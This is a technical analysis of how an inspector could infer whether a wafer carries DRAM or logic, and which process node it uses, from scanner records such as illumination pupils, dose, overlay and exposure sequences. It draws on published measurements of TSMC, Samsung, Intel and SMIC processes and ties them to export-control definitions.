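Liddle and colleagues list EUV pupils for particular layers, some of them distinctive. For the active area of DRAM, where the transistors sit, they show dipoles rotated by 22 degrees for lines at a 26 nm pitch. For the storage node, which connects to the memory capacitor, they show a hexapole, a ring of six poles. The contact holes there form a hexagonal array, which diffracts light in six directions. For logic, they show a small disc for irregularly placed contacts and a freeform pupil for a layer that cuts lines into pieces.

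A hexapole or a dipole at an odd angle would therefore be strong evidence of DRAM. Fine logic patterns mostly run horizontally and vertically, so a logic fab would have little apparent reason to use either pupil for them. An inspector who found that both had been used on the same wafer could be fairly confident that it carried memory, even without seeing a reticle.

The absence of hexapole pupils proves much less, because, as Chen points out, fabs can also make a hexagonal pattern by crossing two sets of lines, each built by multiple patterning, and those exposures wouldn't need a hexapole. Freeform pupils aren't unique to logic. *Improvement of lithography process by using a FlexRay illuminator for memory applications* reports tests of them on a critical DRAM layer. Montgomery reported ASML's own comparison of freeform pupils with four-pole illumination, in which the freeform pupils nearly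 doubled the depth of focus for DRAM and increased it by more than 50% for logic.

Logic chips also contain memory called SRAM, which is built from transistors and has a more complicated layout than DRAM. A presentation at the International Symposium on EUV Lithography (2010) describes the contact and first metal layers of SRAM as complex two-dimensional layouts. *Imec, ASML demonstrate potential of 193nm immersion lithography with freeform illumination* (2010) reports freeform pupils for both layers of a 22 nm SRAM cell. Some DRAM layers also use freeform pupils, so an inspector can't assume that a freeform pupil means logic or that every memory cell, including SRAM, has a simple pupil.

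The pitch itself doesn't distinguish logic from DRAM. In 2018, imec was working on a 32 nm pitch for logic wiring and a 36 nm pitch for DRAM contact holes, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec pushes the limits of EUV lithography single exposure*. The shape and orientation of the pupil are much better evidence, but the inspector should look at as many layers as possible, because both kinds of chip use plain dipoles and four-pole pupils. The pupils probably wouldn't distinguish HBM from ordinary DRAM, because both use the same kind of memory array.

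## What do dose and overlay add?

Dose and overlay are of limited help in narrowing the possibilities that the pupil leaves open. On average, each new node needs more light per unit of area and more accurate placement of its layers. But a change of resist can alter the dose by as much as two or three nodes of progress would, and the easiest overlay figures to obtain describe the scanner rather than the product.

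### Why finer features need more light

Photons land on the resist at random. If a patch of resist receives N photons on average, the actual number typically varies by √N, which gives

relative noise = 1 ÷ √N

Lithographers call this shot noise. Because of it, identical openings in the reticle print contact holes of slightly different sizes.

An EUV photon carries about 92 electronvolts, 14 times as much energy as a photon of 193 nm light, according to *Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?* (2024). The same dose therefore contains fewer photons in EUV than at 193 nm. A dose of 30 mJ/cm² is 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules per square nanometre, and an EUV photon carries 1.47 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, so each square nanometre receives about 20 photons. At 193 nm it would receive about 290.

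At this dose, a square hole 20 nm on each side receives about 8,000 EUV photons, with relative noise of 1.1%. A hole half as wide receives about 2,000, and the noise doubles to 2.2%. To bring it back to 1.1%, the fab would have to quadruple the dose to 120 mJ/cm². The real noise is higher because the resist absorbs only some of the photons, but the dose would still have to quadruple if the absorbed share stays the same.

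The resist adds its own randomness to the shot noise because, as *A Comparison of the Spatial Statistics of Random and Defined-Sequence Photoresist Films* (2024) explains, its ingredients sit at random positions in the film. Sharpness also conflicts with sensitivity. According to *Challenges and limits to patterning using extreme ultraviolet lithography* (2024), edges are rough if each photon changes a large volume of resist, but with a smaller volume per photon, the resist needs many more photons before the developer has a continuous path through it.

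The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), an industry forecast, applies the photon argument to whole nodes. Its *Lithography* (2022) report forecasts that the smallest features will shrink by about 20% at each of the next two nodes. That reduces their area to 64% of what it was, so the dose has to rise by about 50% per node to keep the same number of photochemical events in each feature. An older IRDS projection, based only on keeping feature sizes uniform, has the dose tripling over four nodes, or rising by about 32% per node. *Lithography & Patterning* (2023), also from IRDS, describes that projection as on track.

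### What else changes the dose

Resist chemistry probably matters most. Engineers can measure a resist's sensitivity without printing a pattern. For a resist that washes away where light hits it, they find the dose-to-clear, the smallest dose that removes the film. For a resist that stays where light hits it, they find the dose-to-gel, at which the film starts to survive development.

In *A study of patterning 36nm-pitch logic contact holes in a metal oxide resist* (2023), Tseng, Chen and colleagues at ASML did this by fitting models to wafer data. They got a dose-to-clear of about 10 mJ/cm² for a chemically amplified resist, in which a bake multiplies the effect of each photon, and a dose-to-gel of 16.5 mJ/cm² for a metal-oxide resist. *Fundamental Understanding of Exposure and Process Chemistry for Enhanced Lithography and Stability* (2025) gives 35 mJ/cm² for a different metal-oxide resist,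 defining dose-to-gel as the dose that leaves half the film's thickness. The dose-to-gel of these two metal-oxide resists differs by a factor of about two, even before any pattern is printed. That equals roughly two nodes of dose growth at 50% per node, or nearly three at 32%.

The bake after exposure also affects how much dose a resist needs. According to Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec unlocks lever for EUV dose reduction* (2026), imec raised the oxygen level during this bake from 21% to 50%, and metal-oxide resists became 15–20% faster. A fab that adopted this change could lower its dose without altering the product. The oxygen level is set on the baking equipment, so an inspector with only scanner records wouldn't know why the dose had fallen.

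The pattern and the reticle determine how much of the light reaches the edge of each feature. Tseng and colleagues use the relation

dose to print = dose-to-clear ÷ relative brightness at the feature's edge

where a brightness of 1 means a fully open area. A resist that clears at 10 mJ/cm² would need 80 mJ/cm² if the edge of a hole received one-eighth of the full brightness. That brightness depends on the material of the reticle's absorber and on the reticle's tone, meaning whether it prints a hole as a bright spot or a dark one. In their simulations, a reticle with the usual tantalum absorber could meet the target for uniform holes only down to a 42 nm pitch, whatever the dose. A more reflective absorber, combined with the metal-oxide resist, met the target at 36 nm. Two fabs could therefore print the same holes at quite different doses.

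Higher doses also cost money because they slow the scanner. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3400C* specifies at least 170 wafers per hour at 20 mJ/cm² and 135 at 30 mJ/cm². The industry website SemiWiki calculates that even a 500-watt light source would process fewer than 100 wafers per hour at doses above 100 mJ/cm². A fab may accept less uniform holes to avoid this slowdown. In one comparison, Tseng and colleagues relaxed the uniformity target at pitches of 40 nm and below to keep the doses reasonable.

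Yield favors a higher dose, because missing holes and broken lines become more common as the dose falls. IRDS warns that these defects are much more common than a bell curve would predict. A larger chip has more features that can fail, so it needs a lower defect rate. A fab making very large dies might therefore use a higher dose than it does for small dies on the same process, which would give the inspector a faint clue to the product. But a foundry could just as easily set one dose for all its customers.

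A newer node may even use a lower dose per exposure. With multiple patterning, the scanner prints larger features that later steps shrink or pack more tightly. According to SemiWiki, these larger features can use lower doses.

### Do the doses for successive nodes overlap?

Recent papers on resists mostly concern sensitivity, and the most useful published doses for particular pitches are a few years old. The table lists the EUV doses in order of size.

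| Pattern | Resist | Dose (mJ/cm²) | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pattern | Chemically amplified | 10 | Dose-to-clear, fitted to wafer data | Tseng and colleagues |
| No pattern | Metal-oxide | 16.5 | Dose-to-gel, fitted to wafer data | Tseng and colleagues |
| No pattern | Another metal-oxide | 35 | Dose-to-gel, measured | *Fundamental Understanding of Exposure and Process Chemistry for Enhanced Lithography and Stability* |
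| Lines, 26 nm pitch | Not given | 50 | ASML result | IRDS |
| Holes, 40 nm pitch | Not given | 60 | ASML result | IRDS |
| Holes, 34 nm pitch | Not given | 64 | Forecast for the 3 nm node | IRDS |
| Holes, 36 nm pitch | Both types | About 80 | Simulation | Tseng and colleagues |

An inspector who ranked the patterned layers by dose would put them in the wrong order of pitch. The 26 nm lines needed less dose than the 40 nm holes, partly because some of the noise can average out along a line's length. The two estimates for finer holes are also out of order, at about 80 mJ/cm² for a 36 nm pitch and 64 mJ/cm² for a 34 nm pitch. One is a forecast and the other a simulation, so they aren't directly comparable, but the gap between them is about as large as the change IRDS expects between nodes.

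The ranges for successive nodes therefore almost certainly overlap. The amount of overlap is hard to estimate because foundries don't appear to publish their production doses. Doses at different wavelengths aren't comparable. For example, the 18 mJ/cm² suggested for UCSB's old stepper is higher than the dose-to-gel of the faster metal-oxide resist in the table, although the stepper prints much coarser features.

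A dose by itself should change the inspector's estimate of the node only slightly, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose two neighbouring nodes are equally likely, and the newer one typically uses a 50% higher dose. Suppose also that doses for this kind of layer vary by a factor of two in either direction (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). A dose typical of the newer node would then raise its probability from 50% to only 54%. If knowing the resist, the bake and the reticle type cut the variation to 20%, the same dose would raise the probability to 92%. These spreads are assumptions, but the inspector would clearly benefit from asking about the resist, which isn't one of the scanner's usual settings.

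A very high EUV dose is somewhat better evidence than a low one because it slows down an expensive machine, so the fab probably has a difficult layer to print or an insensitive resist. A low dose could mean a coarse layer, a sensitive resist, multiple patterning or a fab that tolerates more defects.

### Overlay of the machine and overlay of the product

The overlay figure in a scanner's specification comes from test wafers. Raaijmakers's *ASML reduces DUV overlay error to 1 nanometer* describes the test for single-machine overlay, which ASML calls dedicated chuck overlay. The scanner prints 49 marks in each exposure field, in a 7-by-7 grid, and then prints a second layer of marks. Its alignment sensor measures the offset between the two layers.

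Machine-to-machine overlay, or matched machine overlay, applies when one scanner prints the first layer and another prints the second. It is usually worse than single-machine overlay because differences between the scanners' lenses and stages add to the error. ASML's best result for an immersion scanner paired with an EUV scanner was 1.2 nm, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 nm for the immersion scanner alone.

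On-product overlay is the alignment error between layers on product wafers, and it affects whether the chips work. It depends on the fab's processes and corrections as well as its scanners.

| Scanner | Light | Single-machine overlay | Machine-to-machine overlay | Advertised or reported use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NXT:1950i | Immersion DUV | 3 nm | | |
| NXT:2000i | Immersion DUV | 1.4 nm | | 7 and 5 nm logic |
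| NXT:2050i | Immersion DUV | 1 nm | 1.2 nm with an EUV scanner (best result) | 3 nm logic, with EUV; memory |
| NXE:3400B | EUV | 1.4 nm | 2 nm | 7 and 5 nm logic |
| NXE:3600D | EUV | | 1.1 nm | 5 and 3 nm logic; DRAM |
| NXE:3800E | EUV | | 0.9 nm | 2 nm logic; DRAM |

The immersion figures come from Raaijmakers, and AnandTech's *ASML Ships Twinscan NXT:2000i Scanner for 7nm and 5nm DUV* gives the uses of the NXT:2000i. The figures for the oldest EUV model come from ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3400B*, and those for the two newer models come from van Gerven's *ASML's high-NA EUV technology is seeping into low-NA tools*. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3600D* advertises one machine for two logic nodes and for DRAM, so an inspector who knows the exact model number still has several possibilities to consider.

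A scanner's specification is more useful for ruling products out than for identifying them. A fab whose best scanner was no better than HGP Auction's used 1250B, which has an 8 nm overlay limit, would struggle to make a chip with a 2 nm overlay tolerance.

### Overlay requirements by node

Published overlay requirements are incomplete. A roadmap for 2014 to 2028 posted by the Semiconductor Industry Association (2018) calculates them from the half-pitch (half the pitch). The table below uses a similar method for the newest nodes, with tolerances assumed to be one-fifth of the smallest half-pitches in IRDS's 2022 forecast.

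| Node | Smallest half-pitch | Overlay requirement | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | | Under 45 nm | Published, for product wafers |
| Beyond 40 nm | | Under 7 nm | Published target for mass production |
| 7 nm | | A few nanometres | Published without an exact figure |
| 3 nm | 12 nm | About 2.4 nm | Estimate, one-fifth of half-pitch |
| 2.1 nm | 10 nm | About 2.0 nm | Estimate, one-fifth of half-pitch |
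| 1.5 nm to 0.5 nm | 8 nm | About 1.6 nm | Estimate, one-fifth of half-pitch |

The tolerance is enough to easily tell a 130 nm product from a 7 nm one. The estimated difference is only 0.4 nm between the 3 nm and 2.1 nm nodes, and there is no difference between nodes after 1.5 nm, because IRDS projects that the half-pitch will stop shrinking while the node names continue down to 0.5 nm.

The two overlay tables also shouldn't be compared directly, because the single-machine figures leave out the errors that arise on product wafers. For example, the NXE:3400B, which fabs use for 7 nm and 5 nm chips, has a single-machine overlay of 1.4 nm, which is smaller than the estimated requirement for the 1.5 nm node.

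### What a tight tolerance proves

A tight overlay tolerance suggests a demanding layer, but the tolerance may be tight because of how the fab makes the layer. Suppose a fab prints 20 nm lines with 20 nm gaps by interleaving two exposures. If the second exposure lands 2 nm to one side, the gaps alternate between 18 and 22 nm. A single EUV exposure could print all the lines together, so an overlay error would move the whole pattern without changing the gaps. An older node that uses multiple patterning can therefore need overlay as tight as a newer node that doesn't.

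Memory makers also want tight overlay. Bart Paarhuis of ASML told Raaijmakers that memory customers had asked for better overlay between layers printed on the same scanner, and that logic customers wanted better matching between DUV and EUV machines for their 3 nm node.

Even within one node, overlay tolerance can vary between companies. AnandTech reports that chipmakers have their own overlay requirements for 7 nm and 5 nm. One reason is that overlay is only part of the error in a feature's edge position. Adel and Mack (2023), in *Advances in Edge Placement Error Metrology in the Era of Stochastics*, attribute more than half of the permitted edge error to random variation, so a fab with smoother lines could probably allow a little more overlay error in the same chip. Newer nodes also use more self-aligned steps, in which an existing structure guides the next one into place. IRDS expects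 these steps to reduce edge placement error, so the overlay tolerance may not shrink as fast as the pitch.

If the fab hands over its overlay tolerances and several layers have tolerances of about 2 nm, an inspector should be fairly confident that the wafer is on an advanced process. These tolerances barely help distinguish a 5 nm process from a 3 nm one. A tight tolerance on a single layer is weaker evidence until the inspector knows whether multiple patterning explains it.

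Loose tolerances can be stronger evidence if they apply to the whole chip. If no layer needs overlay better than 10 nm, the wafer almost certainly isn't on a leading-edge node. One loose layer means little, because every advanced chip has coarse upper wiring. Measured errors can also be evidence against a leading-edge node, even without the specification. If a fab repeatedly measures errors of 10 nm on its most demanding layers, keeps processing those wafers and sells working chips from them, its product must tolerate such errors. Small measured errors don't show that a wafer is on a leading-edge node, since they may only reflect a good scanner.

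## Can the sequence of exposures identify the process node?

The full list of a wafer's exposures can usually distinguish, for example, a 28 nm process from a 7 nm one. A single recipe often can't, because deposition and etching can make the finished lines two or four times finer than those the scanner printed. Even the full list is poor at distinguishing closely related processes, such as Samsung's 7 nm and 5 nm. A wafer with no EUV exposures may also still carry an advanced chip.

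### What a node name covers

The dimensions behind a node name that matter most here are fin pitch, gate pitch and metal pitch (the pitch of the wires). In most advanced transistors, current flows through thin upright walls of silicon called fins, and a gate that wraps over the fins switches the current on and off. Transistors at 28 nm are planar (flat) and have no fins.

Two companies can use the same node number for very different processes. *Economics in the 3D Era* (Jones, 2020) lists 106 million transistors per square millimetre for Intel's 10 nm process and 55 million for TSMC's. TSMC reached 102 million only with its 7 nm process. Intel later renamed a version of its 10 nm process Intel 7.

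A company can also change a node's name without changing the process. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) describes how CXMT, a Chinese DRAM maker, did this. The 2022 US export controls covered its memory, which had a half-pitch of 18 nm. The 2023 rules changed how half-pitch was calculated, and this put the same process just outside the limit. CXMT also renamed the node from 17 nm or 18.5 nm to 19 nm. An inspector who relied on the node name in a fab's records would have thought the process had become coarser.

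US law needs a firmer definition. Under BIS's *Definitions of Terms*, from the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, a logic chip is "advanced-node" if it has non-planar transistors or a production node of 16/14 nm or less. For the meaning of 16/14 nm, the rule points to a figure in the 2016 edition of the IRDS roadmap. A DRAM chip is advanced if it meets any one of three tests:

- a memory cell smaller than 0.0026 µm²;
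- a density above 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre; or
- more than 3,000 through-silicon vias, the vertical connections that link the dies in a stack of HBM.

eCFR's *Legacy semiconductor*, a separate US definition, treats logic of the 28 nm generation or older as legacy. A planar 20 nm chip would seem to be neither advanced nor legacy.

Scanner records would help with some of these tests. BIS defines the area of a memory cell as the product of two pitches, so an inspector could estimate it from the exposures that print features at those pitches. The area limit equals that of a square about 51 nm on each side. The log doesn't include the number of vias, because the scanner prints all the vias in a field at once. For logic, the shape of the transistor can determine the result, but the scanner doesn't record that either, so the inspector would have to infer from the first few layers that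 the fab was making fins.

### The dimensions behind the names

The table gives pitches in nanometres and density in millions of transistors per square millimetre.

| Class | Process | Fin pitch | Gate pitch | Tightest metal pitch | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/14 nm | TSMC 16 nm | | | | 36 |
| | Samsung 14 nm | | | | 35 |
| | Intel 14 nm | | | | 54 |
| 7 nm | TSMC N7 | 33 | 57 | 40 | 91 |
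| | TSMC N6 | 34 | 57 | About 40 | 108 |
| | Samsung 7 nm | 27 | 54 or 60 | | 101 |
| | Intel 10 nm | | 54 | | 100 |
| | SMIC N+2 | | 63 | 40 | |
| | SMIC N+3 | 32 | 57 | 32.5 | 113 |
| 5 nm | TSMC N5 | 28 | 51 | 28 | 138 |
| | Samsung 5 nm | 27 | 54 or 60 | 36 | 134 |
| | Intel 4 | 30 | 50 | 30 | 123 |
| 3 nm | TSMC N3E | | | | 215 |
| 2 nm | Intel 18A | No fins | | 32 | About 184 |

In *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (2026), Ahmad and Wagner of the research firm SemiAnalysis measured TSMC's N6 and the N+3 process of SMIC, China's leading foundry. The N+2 figures here are derived from the percentage by which they report N+3 shrank from N+2. The N5 figures and most of the other TSMC and Intel figures come from Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm*. Samsung's pitches come from WikiChip, and the densities for Samsung and the 16/14 nm class come from Jones.

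Sources sometimes disagree about the same process. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Starts 5-Nanometer Risk Production* estimates a gate pitch of 54 nm for N7, while Angstronomics gives 57 nm. For N7's density, WikiChip Fuse gives 96 million transistors per square millimetre, Angstronomics 91 million and Jones 102 million. These differences are too small to matter for telling 7 nm from 28 nm, but they would matter to an inspector trying to tell N7 from N6.

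No single dimension ranks the processes correctly. SMIC's N+3 has a tighter metal pitch than Samsung's 5 nm process, although its transistors are less dense. N+3's pitch is also tighter than the 36 nm pitch in Intel's Panther Lake processor, which Intel makes on the far newer 18A process. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* concludes that this doesn't make N+3 competitive with 18A. 18A supports a 32 nm pitch, but Panther Lake doesn't use it, so the tightest pitch on a wafer may be looser than its process allows.

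### Measuring the finished chip

To determine a chip's node, teardown firms buy a phone, remove the processor, slice through it and photograph the cut with an electron microscope. They can then measure the pitches using the image's scale and compare them with those of known processes.

TSMC's 5 nm process (N5) shows why reference dimensions need to be measured. TSMC's 2019 paper on the process didn't give transistor dimensions. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Details 5 nm* used an illustration in the paper to estimate a fin pitch of 25–26 nm and a height of 180 nm for the standard cell, the basic block of a logic layout. Angstronomics later measured images of Apple's A15 processor and got 28 nm and 210 nm. Those dimensions give a density of 138 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with the 185 million that Jones listed in 2020. An inspector who used Jones's figure as a reference would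 have expected much finer features than N5 has.

The clearest case is SMIC, which can't buy EUV scanners. It hasn't published a roadmap for its latest processes, and observers disagreed about whether Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor was a 5 nm chip, a 6 nm chip or an improved version of N+2. TechInsights settled the question by measuring the chip. Its *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified a process called N+3, which is denser than N+2 but well behind the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* also places N+3 closest to improved 7 nm processes, and reports that N+2 is said to be a close copy of TSMC's N7.

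Teardowns can also recover much of the manufacturing sequence. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* reconstructs the chip's complete mask set and the type of patterning used on each layer. Ahmad and Wagner distinguish double from quadruple patterning in their cross-sections, but they don't claim to know which layers of a chip a fab printed with EUV. By contrast, scanner records give the wavelength of every exposure but don't cover the later steps that make the pattern finer.

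### How lines get finer after the exposure

The most direct kind of multiple patterning repeats the exposure. The fab divides the pattern between two reticles, each with every other line. It prints and etches the first set of lines, coats the wafer with fresh resist, then prints and etches the second set in the gaps. Two exposures at an 80 nm pitch produce lines at a 40 nm pitch. The scanner log contains both exposures, normally with different reticle identifiers. A fab can also divide a pattern among three or four reticles.

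The other common method needs only one exposure for the lines. It is called self-aligned double patterning, or spacer doubling:

1. The scanner prints lines at an 80 nm pitch, and an etching machine cuts them into a temporary layer. These temporary lines are called mandrels.
2. A deposition machine coats the mandrels with a thin, even film that covers their tops and sides.
3. An etching machine cuts straight down. It removes the film from the flat surfaces but leaves it standing on the sides of the mandrels, as spacers.
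4. Another etch removes the mandrels. Each one leaves two spacers behind, so the spacers have a pitch of 40 nm.
5. The fab etches the spacer pattern into the layer below.

In quadruple patterning, the fab uses the first spacers as mandrels for a second round. Lines printed at 128 nm become spacers at 64 nm and then at 32 nm. In general,

finished pitch = exposed pitch ÷ 2ⁿ

where n is the number of spacer rounds. The scanner is involved only in step 1. All the later steps happen in deposition and etching machines, so the scanner log looks the same whether n is 0, 1 or 2.

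Spacers form closed loops around the ends of the mandrels, and the long parallel lines also run through places where the circuit needs a gap. The fab removes the unwanted pieces with further exposures, known as cuts. The scanner log records these exposures, and they are one of the best clues that the fab used spacer patterning.

### One exposed pitch, two finished pitches

Measurements of SMIC's N+3 process show how misleading a single recipe could be. The table lists pairs of layers on the same chip that would need almost the same pitch at the scanner. Chipmakers number the wiring layers from the bottom up, starting with M0 or M1. The sigma values come from the dipole formula for an immersion scanner.

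| Pitch at the scanner | Best dipole sigma | Spacer rounds | Finished pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 nm | 0.56 | Two | Fins at 32 nm |
| 128 nm | 0.56 | None | Wires M7 to M10, at 128 nm |
| 80 nm | 0.89 | One | Wires M2, at 40 nm |
| 80–82 nm | 0.87–0.89 | None | Wires M4 to M6, at 80–82 nm |

An inspector with only the recipe for a 128 nm exposure couldn't tell whether it was used to make the finest features on the chip or wires four times coarser. The whole pupil might help a little, since a wiring layer is likely to contain a wider mix of patterns than a layer of fins. But the difference between 32 nm and 128 nm arises entirely after the exposure.

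The exposed pitches for the fins and M2 are inferred from the finished chip. Ahmad and Wagner found that the fins in the processor cores could also have come from mandrels at alternating pitches of 110 and 120 nm, an unusual and complicated arrangement. They then examined the fins in the chip's SRAM, which repeat in a different pattern. A single 128 nm grid with its lines quadrupled explained the fins in both areas.

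The exposed pitch can even get coarser as the finished pitch gets finer. The tightest wires on N+2 have a pitch of about 40 nm, which SMIC could make by printing at 80 nm and doubling once. The wires on N+3 have a pitch of 32.5 nm, so doubling once would require a 65 nm exposure, which is below immersion's theoretical limit of about 71 nm. Ahmad and Wagner's measurements suggest that SMIC prints these wires at 130 nm and quadruples them instead. An inspector who assumed that the newer process had the finer exposed pitch in this layer would therefore mistake N+3 for the older of the two.

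### What the rest of the wafer's exposures add

Much of this ambiguity disappears once someone has joined the logs from different scanners and put one wafer's exposures in order.

Position in the sequence distinguishes the two 128 nm layers, because the fab makes the fins near the start and M7 weeks later, after dozens of other exposures. An early immersion exposure of dense parallel lines, followed by cuts, probably makes fins, while an exposure at the same pitch near the end probably makes wiring.

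The exposures that cut lines into separate wires suggest how closely the lines are spaced. Wires that the scanner prints directly at a 128 nm pitch need no separate cuts, because the reticle already includes their ends and gaps. If two or three immersion exposures follow soon after the line exposure and align to the same marks, the fab is probably cutting lines at a much smaller pitch. The number of cuts doesn't give the exact number of spacer rounds, because it also depends on the layout. The fab's production software would show the number of rounds, since it also covers deposition and etching.

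If a wafer goes through two similar exposures with different reticles, the fab is probably interleaving two halves of one pattern. If both exposures use the same reticle, rework is more likely, for example after a failed overlay check. Rework affects only some wafers, so the inspector should compare many wafers of the same product and count the exposures they all share. Two halves of a pattern may also sit on one reticle, so counting combinations of reticle and image position is safer than counting reticles alone.

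The log also records the light source of each exposure. The number of EUV exposures and the split of DUV exposures between immersion and dry scanners (older machines with no water under the lens) are easy to extract and hard to misread. They are probably more useful than the total number of exposures.

### Exposure counts by node

Foundries rarely publish exposure counts, and most available figures are old, approximate or second-hand. Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore’s Law* gives a series of counts from 28 nm down to 5 nm, but the last two are forecasts made before fabs used EUV in production. James reports in Semiconductor Digest that TSMC's actual 5 nm process has more than ten EUV layers. TrendForce's *Samsung’s 2nm Node Will Reportedly Feature 30% More EUV Layers* (2024) repeats EUV layer counts for Samsung from the Korean outlet TheElec.

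| Process | Total mask layers | EUV layers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 40–50 | | Semiconductor Engineering |
| 14 and 10 nm | 60 | | Semiconductor Engineering |
| 7 nm without EUV | 80–85, forecast | 0 | Semiconductor Engineering |
| 5 nm without EUV | Perhaps 100, forecast | 0 | Semiconductor Engineering |
| TSMC 5 nm | Several fewer than its 7 nm process | More than 10 | SemiWiki; James |
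| Samsung 3 nm | | 20 | TrendForce |
| Samsung 2 nm | | High 20s | TrendForce |

A news item reposted by Nenni in *Photomask in shortage from China and AI chip development* gives roughly similar totals of about 30 masks for an older process and 70 to 80 for the most advanced. It also reports that 7 nm chips need more masks without EUV than with it.

*The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a think-tank report on Chinese chipmaking from the American Enterprise Institute, says that a 7 nm logic chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps. It adds that without EUV, a fab has to double or quadruple the steps for the dozen or so most critical layers. It is unclear whether the 80 includes these extra steps. If it doesn't, doubling the steps for 12 layers would bring the total to at least 92, and quadrupling them would bring it to at least 116. The report's source is a 2016 article in *Semiconductor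 Engineering*, so the figure of 80 isn't independent support for the one in the table.

The institute also writes that a fab must expose each critical layer two, three or four times. This is true when the fab interleaves exposures, but spacer patterning needs only one exposure for the lines, plus those for the cuts. If SMIC uses spacers as widely on N+3 as Ahmad and Wagner's measurements suggest, its exposure count could be well below 116.

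The total number of exposures rises steadily from 28 nm to 7 nm and then falls at TSMC's 5 nm process, the company's first to use fewer masks than its predecessor. According to TSMC's paper, the total fell because EUV layers replaced at least four times as many immersion layers for cuts, contacts, wires and the vertical connections between wires, although James points out that it is unclear what is being compared. A total of 80 could therefore come from a 7 nm or a 5 nm chip, and the inspector would need the EUV count to tell which.

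Total exposure counts also vary between products on the same process, because designers choose how many wiring layers to use. Ahmad and Wagner note that even two phone processors on one process can have very different upper wiring. Each extra wiring layer needs at least one exposure for its wires and one for the connections below them, so four extra layers would add at least eight exposures. That could easily offset the drop of several masks from TSMC's 7 nm process to its 5 nm process. To identify the node, the inspector should give most weight to the transistor layers and the lowest wiring, where the process sets the pitches.

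### Reading two hypothetical wafers

The two logs below are invented, but their counts are broadly consistent with the published counts. In both, there is no rework and every exposure takes place on a monitored scanner.

| | Wafer A | Wafer B |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct exposures | 78 | 92 |
| EUV | 13 | 0 |
| Immersion DUV | 27 | 54 |
| Dry DUV | 38 | 38 |
| First dense line layer | Immersion, dipole at 0.64 | Immersion, dipole at 0.56 |
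| Tightest EUV layer | Dipole at 0.73 | None |
| First fine wiring | EUV, with few cuts | Immersion, dipole at 0.55, then three more immersion exposures |

Wafer A's 13 EUV exposures fit TSMC's 5 nm process (N5) and are fewer than the 20 reported for Samsung's 3 nm process. The EUV dipole at 0.73 suits a 28 nm pitch, the tightest metal pitch on N5. The first dense layer has an exposed pitch of 112 nm, which would become 56 nm after one spacer round or 28 nm after two. The table of processes lists no fin pitch near 56 nm, but it lists a 28 nm fin pitch for N5.

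Three fairly separate clues therefore suggest the 5 nm class. DRAM makers also use EUV, and Jones expected them to use more of it with each generation. But a DRAM chip has only a few levels of wiring, so a long alternation of wire and connection layers would point to logic. If the fab belongs to TSMC, the inspector could be confident that the wafer is on N5 or one of its variants. In an unknown fab, Intel 4 would remain possible. Its 30 nm metal pitch corresponds to a dipole at 0.68, and a fab might move its poles from there to the recorded position for other reasons.

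Wafer B has no EUV exposures, but its other counts make an old product implausible. It has 54 immersion exposures alone, while a 28 nm chip has 40 to 50 mask layers in total. Its total number of exposures is also far above the 60 listed for 14 nm. An inspector who looked only for EUV might pass the wafer as an old product.

The dipoles at 0.56 and 0.55 correspond to exposed pitches of 128 and 130 nm. Two spacer rounds would reduce these to 32 nm for the fins and 32.5 nm for the wires, which match SMIC's N+3. One round would give 64 and 65 nm, but a process that coarse wouldn't need 92 exposures, or three cut exposures for its wires. The wafer is probably in the 7 nm class, and N+3 is the best match in the table. On an N+2 wafer, the first fine wiring should have a dipole near 0.89, because its 40 nm wires need only one spacer round.

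This last step relies on what teardowns have shown about N+2 and N+3. Without that information, the inspector could still conclude that wafer B holds advanced chips made with DUV multiple patterning, but would have much less reason to choose a particular process.

### Processes that leave similar records

Samsung's 7 nm and 5 nm processes have the same fin pitch and gate pitch, according to WikiChip. An inspector who knew only these pitches couldn't tell the two processes apart, though their scanner records might differ in the wiring layers or in the number of EUV exposures.

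TSMC's N7 and N6 are also hard to tell apart. Ahmad and Wagner explain that N6 fits in more transistors by changing the layout, without directly shrinking the pitches. The light source helps distinguish them, since N6 uses EUV and the original N7 doesn't. But fewer EUV exposures don't always mean an older process. According to SemiAnalysis, TSMC's N3E uses fewer than the first version of N3. Angstronomics says that variants of a process usually keep its critical dimensions, apart from a slightly looser gate pitch. An inspector can therefore expect to identify a family of processes more often than an exact one.

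An agreement that covers everything at 16/14 nm and below wouldn't need to distinguish N7 from N6, but it would need to distinguish planar 20 nm chips from the first chips with fins, which would be difficult. According to Angstronomics, TSMC's 16 nm process, its first with fins, was only slightly denser than the planar process before it. The wiring exposures for the two could look much alike, so the classification would depend on a few exposures early in the sequence. An agreement could avoid some of this difficulty by setting its limit between processes whose records differ more sharply.

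As with pupils, comparing the whole sequence with a known example would probably work better than calculating from pitches. A laboratory could tear down one finished chip from each process in a fab, and the fab would hand over the scanner records for the same product. Later wafers with the same transistor layers and lower wiring would almost certainly be on the same process. Fabs keep adjusting their processes, so the inspector would have to allow for small changes, and would need a new reference chip whenever the fab introduced a new process. The laboratory would also see the circuit of each reference chip, but any competitor can already tear down a chip that is on sale.

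### Why the scanner's model doesn't settle the node

Reading the scanner's model number would be much easier than reconstructing a sequence of 90 exposures. Export controls already depend partly on evidence like the model number. The American Enterprise Institute describes current controls as based on the production node or end use the buyer declares. Buyers can therefore legally import a machine for older chips and use it, with multiple patterning, to make much more advanced ones.

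Ball (2025) testified to the US House of Representatives that ASML's immersion scanners can make both 28 nm and 7 nm chips. The Dutch government has allowed exports of one model, the NXT:1980i, to certain Chinese firms for making older chips. Patel and colleagues report that SMIC has an overhead track that carries wafers between a fab that makes advanced logic and a neighbouring fab that is allowed to import tools because it declares only legacy processes.

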